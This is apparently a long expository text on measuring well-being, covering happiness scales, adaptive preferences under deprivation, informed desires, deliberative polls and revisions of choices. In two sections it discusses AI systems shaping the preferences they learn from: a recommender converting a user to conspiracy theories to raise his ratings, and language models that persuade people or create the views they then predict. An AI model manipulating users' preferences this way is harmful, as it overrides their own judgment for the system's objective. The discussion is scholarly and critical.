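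Their well-being, measured by an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the distribution past about 4 per cent of other people. Their answers to text messages about their feelings during the four weeks also became more positive, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott and other researchers found that emotional state improved by a similarly small amount, 0.06 standard deviations.

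After the four weeks, the people who had left Facebook asked for up to 14 per cent less money than the comparison group to stay off it for another four weeks. Several weeks later, they were still using the Facebook app about 22 per cent less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users.

Valuations may have fallen because people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. Or a month away may have weakened a habit, in which case the earlier, higher valuation accurately reflected how much they would have lost by leaving at the time. Either way, most of the valuation remained. Some of what remained may reflect the disadvantage of leaving while one's friends stay, as with the students on TikTok and Instagram. Since the experiment excluded everyone who asked for 102 dollars or more, it doesn't show how leaving would affect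 the people who valued Facebook most.

### Reversing a ranking by relabelling the scale

Which of two towns has the higher average happiness can depend on how we score the answers. Suppose 100 people in one town all say they are "pretty happy", while in another town 40 say "not too happy" and 60 say "very happy". If we score "not too happy" as 0, "pretty happy" as 1 and "very happy" as 2, the first town averages 1 and the second 1.2. But we can't tell from the answers that "pretty happy" is exactly halfway between the other two. If we score it 1.5, everyone's answers stay in the same order, but the first town now has the higher average, at 1.5.

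This reversal would be impossible if the second town had fewer people at the bottom and more at the top than the first. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that even then we would not be safe, because people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose this gives group A an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Group A looks happier. Now replace each person's happiness *h* with e^*h*, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The average of e^*h* for a bell curve is e raised to the mean plus half the squared standard deviation, so the new averages are

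A: e^(1 + 0.5) ≈ 4.5

B: e^(0 + 2) ≈ 7.4

and group B comes out ahead. Some stretching or squeezing of this kind will reverse the ranking unless the two standard deviations are exactly equal, which almost never happens in a large sample.

Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the claim that happiness is lowest in middle age. None of the findings held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the conclusion about Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods, depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one.

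### How much relabelling is plausible?

The mathematics is right, but it shows only that some relabelling would reverse a ranking, and that relabelling may be far-fetched. In the example of the two towns, the ranking reverses if "pretty happy" scores more than 1.2. The step from "unhappy" to "pretty happy" would then be more than one and a half times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", which is easy to believe. If the second town had 10 unhappy people and 90 very happy ones, "pretty happy" would have to score more than 1.8, and the first step would have to be more than nine times as large as the second.

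How people use these scales therefore matters. Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur have studied how far scale use would have to depart from equal steps to overturn published results, and their evidence suggests that people space the numbers fairly evenly. In a 2022 paper, Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, partner or home, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This is hard to explain if the numbers are arbitrary, but it does not prove that each step represents an equal change in feeling, since the link between feeling and leaving might itself be uneven.

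Another reply is to compare medians. If the middle person in one group is happier than the middle person in another, that stays true however the scale is relabelled, as long as people stay in the same order. But medians can't be summed, so the council can't use them to work out how much good its 160 WELLBYs represent. The residency study avoids the problem by using only the order in which each student's ratings placed her own four programmes, so stretching the happiness scale can't explain the gap it found between ratings and choices.

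People may also use the same scale differently. One respondent may never give a 10 on principle, while another gives one after any good week. In 2023 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and two other economists tested a correction on about 3,350 online workers. They added calibration questions that everyone should answer the same way, and treated differences in the answers as differences in scale use. These differences were substantial and varied with demographic characteristics, and correcting for them changed some standard results. The method assumes that someone who rates the calibration questions generously is equally generous in rating her own life.

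Together, the replies make it reasonable to trust a large difference in ratings between similar groups. The WELLBY also requires each one-point step on the scale to represent the same amount of welfare. If a point near the bottom represents twice as much welfare as one near the top, the council's sums are wrong even if every ranking is right. The next section discusses a further problem, the high ratings given by some people living in hardship.

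### When ratings and choices conflict

Suppose a medical student ranks a famous hospital first, although she expects to be happier at a smaller one. A preference theorist can accept her choice as good evidence of what is best for her, because she spent months on it, had plenty of advice and had good reason to rank honestly. On this view, her happiness rating leaves out things she wants. But some of what she wants may concern her partner's life more than her own. A preference theorist who counts only desires about a person's own life would have to exclude those desires, and the ranking doesn't show how much they influenced it.

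A hedonist would say that the student is choosing a worse life for herself unless the famous hospital brings her enough pleasure later. She may still have good reasons for the choice, such as her partner's happiness or her future patients, but they don't make it better for her. A hedonist would look at how she feels from day to day over her whole career rather than at her life-satisfaction rating, since someone can be satisfied with a life that contains little pleasure. For the same reason, the text-message responses in the Facebook experiment matter more to a hedonist than the improvement in the overall index, and they make the case for leaving Facebook look weaker.

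A preference theorist would give more weight to the valuations of people who had tried a month without Facebook, since they had a better idea of what they were giving up. Those people still wanted to be paid to stay off it, so on this view Facebook remained worth something to them, though less than they had first said.

An objective-list theorist would look at what people gained and lost when they left, and would treat neither the payments nor the ratings as decisive. People spent more time with friends and family, which is on most lists, but they also watched more television alone and knew less about the news. The experiment measured each of these changes, but the theorist has to decide how much an evening with friends is worth compared with knowing what the government did that week.

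## Judging preferences formed under deprivation

Some people in great hardship rate their lives highly, ask for little and do nothing to change their situation. An analyst who takes this at face value will conclude that they already have most of what they want. In the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses a fable to explain why that conclusion is wrong. A hungry fox can't reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, he loses nothing by going without them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

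Elster calls preferences adaptive when a lack of good options has shaped them. If someone's preferences adjusted completely to whatever she had, every policy would satisfy them equally well, so they could not help anyone choose between policies.

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who ask for little because they have always had little. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but only about 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows are unlikely to have been so much healthier. They may have come to regard poor health as normal, although they may also have been less willing to complain to an interviewer.

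### Vasanti and Jayamma

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses the problem through two women she met in India. Vasanti, from Ahmedabad, stayed for years with a husband who drank, gambled and beat her. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti thought the beatings were bad but also part of a woman's lot. She later returned to her own family and earned a small income making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers lent her money for another machine, but she disliked depending on them. A women's organisation helped her get a bank loan, which she used to repay them, and offered classes in reading and writing.

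Jayamma carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala for more than 40 years. The kiln paid men more and promoted them to skilled work, but it never promoted women. She did not protest, because she saw this as the way things were and would remain.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She would instead start from a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, even though many people have preferred not to grant some of them to women.

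### Why the sources can all be wrong together

Jayamma's years at the kiln don't show that she preferred carrying bricks to skilled work, because nobody offered her the choice. If an interviewer had asked what she wanted from the job, she might not have mentioned a promotion she thought impossible. If she had rated her satisfaction, she might have compared her job with what other women at the kiln could expect. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such adaptation as a commonly given reason for not equating well-being with happiness.

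Agreement among a person's choices, stated preferences and considered judgments is weaker evidence than usual when deprivation may have shaped all three. If each were wrong one time in five, for unrelated reasons, all three would be wrong together less than one time in a hundred. If a lifetime of poor options distorted all three, they could be wrong together as often as one time in five.

Gabriel warns that an AI system following people's preferences may act on badly compromised data that reflect entrenched discrimination. For example, a job-matching program that learned from the kiln workers' preferences might keep recommending brick-carrying to women.

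### Four tests

Philosophers disagree about which preferences an analyst should distrust. The table applies four proposed tests to Jayamma's acceptance of her position at the kiln.

| Test | A preference is suspect if | Jayamma's case |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (Elster) | An unconscious process made her stop wanting what she could not get | Suspect if she stopped wanting promotion without noticing, but not if she only stopped asking |
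| Basic flourishing (Nussbaum, Khader) | It conflicts with goods that everyone needs, and bad conditions helped to produce it | Suspect, because she accepted exhausting work, low pay and unequal treatment |
| Endorsement (Bruckner) | She would not stand by it on reflection | Depends on what she would say after thinking about it |
| New options | It changes once she has better options | Unknown, because the kiln never promoted women |

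Elster distinguishes the fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, from someone who follows Stoic or Buddhist advice and deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have. The fox's preference changes without his awareness. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that people should judge for themselves which of theirs are worth pursuing. A teenager who grows too tall for ballet and comes to love rowing has adapted to her options, but she has no reason to distrust her love of rowing.

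Suppose Jayamma saw early on that she would never be promoted at the kiln and trained herself not to care. Her preference would pass Elster's test and, if she still stood by it, Bruckner's as well. It would fail the flourishing test, since she would still be doing exhausting work for low pay. If instead her ambition had faded without her noticing, but she looked back on her work with pride, her preference would fail Elster's test and pass Bruckner's.

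Elster's test is hard to use because it requires a history of someone's desires that nobody has recorded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* treats unconscious adaptation to oppression as a hard case for theories of autonomy. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that a test for lack of autonomy picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions little guidance. She concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of what is good for people.

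The flourishing test is easier for an outsider to apply than Bruckner's, but the person being judged may dispute the outsider's list of goods. Bruckner's test gives her the final say, but if she has learned to expect little, she may endorse her low expectations even on reflection. Bruckner accepts that the reflection must meet some standard, but he thinks requiring full information about every alternative is too demanding. The next section examines that requirement.

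A person can choose differently without changing her preferences, so the new-options test is harder to apply to Vasanti than it seems. She left her husband and then looked for ways to become more independent. Suppose she always ranked an independent life above her marriage, and her marriage above destitution. She would have stayed while destitution was the only alternative and left once she could support herself. If her preference had been adaptive, she would have ranked the marriage above independence. She would have stayed in either case while independence was out of reach, but asking her about independence might have shown which ranking she held.

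### Sensible choices among bad options

Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that the women in Nussbaum's examples took the best they could get, and did not prefer their lives to the alternatives that outsiders consider better. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she argues that a preference theory can therefore easily explain why poor women are badly off, since they can't get what they prefer.

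*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* gives the example of a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on marrying a financially stable man. The paper argues that forced trade-offs like this one are not adaptive preferences. It would be insulting, and probably false, to tell this mother that poverty had distorted her values. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* treats deprived people as making reasonable choices within narrow limits, and opposes accounts that portray women as mere victims of their cultures.

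This objection is a good reason not to infer poor judgment from a bad outcome. But it doesn't make a person's choice better evidence of what is good for her, because the choice still shows only how she ranked the options she had. Baber also argues that people who really have acquired a taste for bad conditions are usually better off getting what they want. So an analyst who suspects adaptation has a stronger case for adding options than for taking away the one the person chose. Forcing Vasanti out of her marriage before she had somewhere to live might have made her life worse.

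### Disability, and who is mistaken

Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say that they would not want to be without their disability. Critics who assume that disability makes life worse can dismiss this as an adaptive preference, one that people form because they can't have the alternative. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that these critics must already assume that disability is bad for people, although disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence on that question. The critics' reasoning would also let them dismiss a gay man who is glad to be gay in a hostile society.

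Barnes's argument is a problem for the flourishing test whenever people disagree about whether something is harmful. It is much less of a problem when someone says she is content with too little food, because doctors can show what malnutrition does to her body.

Measurement can sometimes help settle who is mistaken. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 people with kidney failure. Most such patients spend about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filters their blood. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, they used experience sampling to measure everyone's mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

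| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without ever having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

Healthy people expected to be in a bad mood on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients' average mood was good. The gap of 0.13 between the two groups' average moods could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the true gap could be as large as about 0.3, but that is still less than a third of the difference healthy people expected between a typical week and life on dialysis.

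Only 35 per cent of eligible patients took part, but those who declined and answered a short questionnaire reported a similar mood. The patients might also have called a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this, because in their other research patients and healthy people disagreed more on scales with clearly defined points. They also found little sign that patients exaggerated, since patients remembered their week accurately and rated their own health much lower than the healthy group rated theirs.

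Unlike the fox, the patients still thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill. They too seem to have been wrong about this, since the healthy people's average was only 0.83. The patients' mood had largely adapted to dialysis, but they had not persuaded themselves that health was worthless. So an analyst shouldn't treat a good mood as evidence that someone has stopped wanting what she lacks. Patients may also want health for reasons other than mood, such as what it would let them achieve.

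### Systems that shape the preferences they learn from

An AI system can change people's preferences while learning from them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a man called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100, so three exposures are worth 100 in total, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him, even though he didn't want this at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

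Holding the system to Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he already believed conspiracy theories when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him believing them, and would draw him back if he changed his mind. A career adviser that learned Jayamma's ambitions while she was working at the kiln could likewise keep steering her towards carrying bricks.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that the system often can't act. One cautious rule lets the system act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

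The same numbers could describe a student who dislikes mathematics until a tutor gets her to practise, and most people would welcome that influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right objective. Khader's argument supports a similar conclusion about deprivation, because someone has to judge which changes are good for a person. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that designers measure and limit a system's influence on what people come to want. This would matter for AI companions, for example, if people wanted them more the longer they used them.

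### Collecting better evidence

1. Record the options a person had when she chose, what each would have cost her, and whether she knew about them. In Vasanti's case, a record of her marriage should include whether she had money of her own and somewhere else to live.
2. Ask about options she lacked, and describe them concretely. "Would you take the men's job at the men's wage if the kiln offered it?" is better than "Are you happy with your work?" Ask separately what she wants and what she expects to get.
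3. Measure her preferences again after her access changes, and compare them with those of people whose access has stayed the same.

Suppose 15 of 100 women at a group of kilns say they want skilled work. The owners then open skilled work to women at half of the kilns, chosen at random. A year later, 60 per cent of the women at those kilns say they want it, compared with 18 per cent at the others. The difference shows that access affected what the women said they wanted. It doesn't show which preference is better for them, because the new preference also depends on circumstances. Women who have done both skilled and unskilled work are better placed to compare the two.

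Satisfaction can fall even as people's prospects improve. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not complain about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then became much more discontented and began to demand water and electricity. An analyst who tracked only their satisfaction would have judged the programme a failure.

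## Giving people information and time to reconsider

After seeing a log of her usage, the viewer from the first section settled on 45 minutes of videos an evening. Many philosophers would trust that figure more than the 90 minutes she watches or the 30 she names when asked, because they think what matters is what a person would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. But nobody knows all the facts, so an analyst can only give people some information and time, and then has to find out whether their answers have improved or merely changed.

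### The informed self

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. A fear of dogs that began with one childhood bite might not survive such exposure.

In 1986 Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want his uninformed self to drink clear liquids instead. Railton argued that what is good for a person is what he would want for his actual self if he were fully informed. David Lewis argued in 1989 that something is a value if we would desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible.

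Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in 2004. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that simply obeyed would hand him the wrong box. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Fred can confirm that he would have wanted box B by looking inside, but an AI's prediction of what someone would want after a thousand years of thought can't be checked this way, because nobody has thought for that long.

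### Can anyone be fully informed?

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no one could know enough to compare all the lives open to her. Reading about a life doesn't tell her what living it is like, so she would need something close to first-hand experience of each one. But what it is like to live some lives depends on not knowing the others. A woman who grows up in an Amish community and knows little of the outside world has an experience that someone who remembers twenty other lives can't have. The person comparing lives could forget each one before starting the next, but she would still have to recall them all together at the end, and her memories of one might affect her view of another.

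Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people's characters affect how they experience things. A timid woman and a bold one would experience the same career differently, and nobody can be both timid and bold while comparing the two experiences. Rosati also asked why people should defer to a version of themselves that so much knowledge had turned into a stranger. Sobel similarly worried that the informed self might pity the ordinary one enough to wish her dead, as some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

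Railton's account offers a partial reply, because the informed self says what she would want for her ordinary self, not what she would want in her own position. A wine expert can choose a bottle for a beginner without assuming that the beginner shares her taste, but this works only if she still cares what the beginner enjoys. As a further safeguard, Rosati proposed in 1996 that the informed self's view should count only if the ordinary person, thinking as well as people normally can, would accept the way that self became informed as a reason to listen to her.

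A more modest reply is that people need only the facts that bear on the decision, not full information. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, but he doesn't need to have lived as a monk. This standard seems right for anyone collecting evidence. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much stronger against full information as a definition of welfare than against the practice of informing people before asking what they prefer.

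Better-informed preferences are not always closer to the ones that matter. A patient who learns a drug's side effects but not its benefits may choose worse than one who knows neither. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) acknowledge this problem in their own experiment, one of several that let people revise their choices.

### Letting people correct their own choices

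Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, to consider six rules for choosing between lotteries. Under one rule, someone who takes the black lottery when black, grey and white are available should also take black when only black and grey are. Participants could have each rule applied to a later choice, with real money at stake, or make that choice themselves. They accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time, but accepted reversed rules, such as switching from black to grey when white is removed, only about 10 per cent of the time.

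Participants then chose between lotteries and broke the rules they had accepted about as often as rules they had not accepted. The researchers showed them each conflict between their choices and an accepted rule, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
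| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made changes that left a conflict, or changed both | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule by either revising the choices or rejecting the rule, they revised the choices about four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

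That conclusion now looks too broad. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for each person having made many choices. People corrected their choices to fit a standard rule significantly more often than a reversed one for only two of the six rules, the black-and-grey rule and transitivity. Under transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The paper also tested the black-and-grey rule on 451 Americans online. On average, they corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the standard rule and 7 per cent of their violations of the reversed one. The same calculation gives 71 and 17 per cent in the original laboratory data. The effect is real for this rule, but the online participants left most of their violations uncorrected.

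Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that absurd reversed rules had made the standard ones look better, so they left the reversed rules out. They also showed people what both lotteries would pay for each possible random number, and let them revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. About 70 per cent of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional, meaning that the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it.

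One of their examples shows why someone might do so. Two lotteries each give a 20 per cent chance of 30 euros. The first also gives a 42 per cent chance of 9 euros and the second only a 38 per cent chance, so the first is slightly better. But one random number decides both, and for one number in five the second lottery pays 30 euros while the first pays nothing. A person who would hate to miss those 30 euros has a reason to take the second. (For this particular kind of violation, intentional cases did not significantly outnumber mistakes.)

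The two designs therefore led to nearly opposite conclusions about what people think of their own choices. Revising a choice is good evidence that the original was a mistake only if the person could see the reasons for keeping it as well as the reasons for changing it.

### Reconsidering how much risk to take

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions offered the same two investments but described them differently. Twenty-five per cent of students chose one of the investments when the question presented the chances in two stages, and 43 per cent chose it when the question combined the stages. The researchers showed students their conflicting answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. As a placebo, they also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed.

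The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later made conflicting answers consistent 46 per cent of the time. They changed matching answers only 1.9 per cent of the time, so the invitation to reconsider was not enough to make them switch. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent. Conflicts remained as common as before for only one principle, that an option someone has already turned down should not affect her next choice.

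The students' revisions made their choices more consistent, but not noticeably more cautious or bold. The estimated random error in their choices fell by 70 per cent, while their average attitude to risk showed no systematic change, although the estimates of that average were imprecise.

It is less clear that the students were uncovering preferences they already had. When they explained their revisions, they said in 46 per cent of answers that they had made a mistake, but in 38 per cent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. If reflection leads to a settled preference, the same person should also reach the same answer on different days. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5 per cent of initial choices matched across the sessions, compared with 77.7 per cent of final ones, a small improvement after about two hours of questions.

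### How a deliberative poll works

People can check their lottery choices against a rule by themselves, but to reconsider their views on immigration or energy policy they also need facts and other people's arguments. James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to provide both, and ran the first one in Britain in 1994. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports more than 150 polls in 50 countries since then.

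1. Survey a random sample of the public on specific proposals.
2. Invite them to an event, and send them briefing material that people on different sides have checked for balance.
3. Assign them at random to small groups, each with a moderator who keeps the discussion civil and brings in quiet members.
4. Let the groups put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. Repeat the survey in private, without asking the groups to reach agreement.
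6. Give both surveys to a control group that does not take part.
7. Survey both groups again months later.

The control group matters because opinions also change in response to the news. Suppose support for a carbon tax rises from 40 to 55 per cent among participants and from 40 to 45 per cent in the control group. The event accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. It may still be unclear whether the briefing, the experts or the discussion produced those 10 points. Fishkin told Colorado Politics (2026) that participants not only acquire information but also hear arguments on both sides and judge their merits.

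### America in One Room

In September 2019 more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy. According to Participedia, the organisers used stratified sampling so that both the participants and the control group would resemble the electorate. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and felt less hostile towards each other.

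Participants' new opinions seem to have lasted less well than their interest in politics. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, says that people's attitudes moderated in the short run but that they ultimately went back to their old views. But Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that about a year later participants still differed from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. According to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, these effects were most likely among participants who had come to follow politics more closely.

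A return to old views could mean that the mood of the weekend, more than the arguments, had changed people's minds. It could also mean that they forgot the arguments, or went home to friends and news channels that repeated only one side. An analyst could send a random half of the participants a short reminder of the arguments on both sides before the final survey. If the reminder brought the new opinions back, forgetting would be the better explanation.

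### Asking the public about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the same method for questions about AI. Its 2023 forum on chatbots, commissioned by Meta, included about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In every country, a majority accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew. Designers can use that condition, and a survey asking only whether people like chatbots would not have revealed it.

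In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. With only 52 people, the Colorado group had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it could reveal only large differences from the country as a whole. A 2026 forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users, involved Meta, Microsoft and several other companies. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) reports 503 participants from the United States and India and lists privacy and high-stakes decisions among the topics.

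### Group pressure and the briefing

Discussion can also make people more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of liberals in Boulder and of conservatives in Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal, the conservatives became more conservative, and members of each group agreed more with one another. People in a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for what they already believe, and they may not want to seem half-hearted.

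Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll removes these conditions by mixing people at random, using moderators and keeping the final answers private. He, Robert Luskin and two colleagues examined the small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no regular tendency for them to become more extreme or more uniform. Fishkin was assessing his own invention, but the result makes sense, since the Colorado groups included no one with opposing views. It suggests that discussion alone doesn't make judgments more considered and that much depends on who takes part.

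The briefing may change people's opinions more than the discussion does. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest, and reported in 2003 that most of the change in opinion came while jurors were absorbing information, before the main discussions. A one-sided briefing could therefore decide the outcome even if the discussion is well moderated. Organisers answer that an advisory committee with members from opposing sides approves the text. That should remove false claims and obvious slant, but a committee can still leave out an option that none of its members favours.

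To measure the briefing's influence, organisers could have two teams with opposing views each write a version that the committee accepts as fair, then give each version to a random half of the participants. If support for a proposal ended at 54 per cent with one version and 56 with the other, the choice of version would hardly matter, but if it ended at 40 and 70, the poll's result would depend largely on which version participants read.

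### Reflecting with a language model

Researchers can use a language model to question people one at a time, which costs much less than a weekend event. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) did this to learn what each person meant by "respectful". Their 21 participants watched a simulated agent collect apples in a small grid where each of four agents owned an orchard.

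The participant first explained in a few sentences whether the agent had behaved respectfully in several varied clips. The model then guessed which features she was using and suggested others. One example of a feature in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the work, is whether the agent helps to pick up rubbish. She could accept or reject the suggestions and revise her explanations. The program then asked her about the clip that was hardest for the model to classify. Finally, the model used the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new clips.

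Its balanced accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective dialogue. This measure gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing scores 50 per cent. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and accuracy was 65 per cent with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27. A simple model trained on 30 of each person's own answers did better in the car study, with 79 per cent accuracy, but the dialogue needed only six examples.

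The comparison doesn't show that reflection brought people closer to what they valued. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, revised their explanations, so the dialogue may have helped mostly by giving the model more information. Participants also labelled the test clips after the conversation. If the model's remark about rubbish persuaded a participant to care about rubbish, her labels would reflect that, and the model would score well for predicting a view it had helped to create. Interviews suggest that this sometimes happened, since several participants changed their definition of respect in response to the model's suggestions.

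In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to combine many people's reflections. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. It keeps asking what the participant would pay attention to in making a good choice, and summarises the answer on a "values card". Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one card's value to another's, and say whether that person has become wiser. Each yes adds support for an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows form a "moral graph", and the values whose incoming arrows have the most support count as the wisest for that situation.

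In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. Those figures are high for a topic like abortion, but they measure satisfaction with the process rather than the quality of the judgments. A language model wrote the stories, and a well-told story of personal growth can make almost any change look wise. Designers could test for this effect by telling some participants the story in reverse, as Nielsen and Rehbeck reversed their rules.

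### Telling reflection from persuasion

Reflection and persuasion can both change someone's mind with true statements, so checking the facts is not enough to tell them apart. The difference is whether the person's new view depends on reasons she has weighed, so that different reasons would have led her to a different view, or on what someone else wants her to think.

Cosmos Institute proposes that an AI system's influence on someone's views should resemble the influence of a deliberative poll on the same topic. In the researchers' test, DeliberationBench, conversations with language models shifted people's political attitudes in broadly the same directions as earlier polls had. The shifts were modest compared with those in research where models had instructions to persuade. The comparison is useful because a model that consistently pushed people the other way would deserve investigation.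 But a model could also use flattery to lead people to a deliberative poll's conclusions, and if the poll's briefing had a slant, a model with the same slant would pass the test.

A more direct test of whether the facts or the adviser shaped people's answers is to vary the adviser. Suppose one viewer goes through her usage log with an adviser from the video company, and a similar viewer goes through hers with an adviser from a sleep clinic. Both advisers have the same facts and as much time as they like. If a hundred such pairs settle on about 45 minutes of viewing with either adviser, the facts probably account for most of their choice. If they settle on 80 minutes with the company's adviser and 20 with the clinic's, neither figure is good evidence of what they want.

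Researchers can also keep the same adviser but change the reasons. If the viewer cut her evening viewing to 45 minutes because she believed she was losing an hour of sleep to videos, she should reconsider when a sleep tracker shows that she loses five minutes. If she sticks to 45 minutes and can't say why, the stated reason probably wasn't why she cut back, although she may have had another that she finds hard to put into words.

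She should also learn how the conversation worked, including what the adviser stood to gain and what he left out, and then be able to change her answer in private. Asking again a month later helps rule out a passing mood or a wish to please him. But whether a change lasts is weak evidence by itself, because the effects of advertising can last for years and people forget good arguments.

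## Reading the demand for commitment devices

Someone who decides, after thinking it over, to watch videos for 45 minutes an evening may still watch for 90 the next day. If she expects this, she may pay for an app that locks her out after 45. Economists call the app a commitment device because she uses it to restrict or penalise her own later choices. If her preferences never changed, she would have no use for one, because she could ignore any option she didn't want. Her payment is therefore evidence that what she wants now conflicts with what she expects to choose later.

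### Present bias

The usual explanation is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes immediately. In the simplest model, a person counts what happens now in full and multiplies everything later by a fraction, usually written β:

value = now + β × everything later

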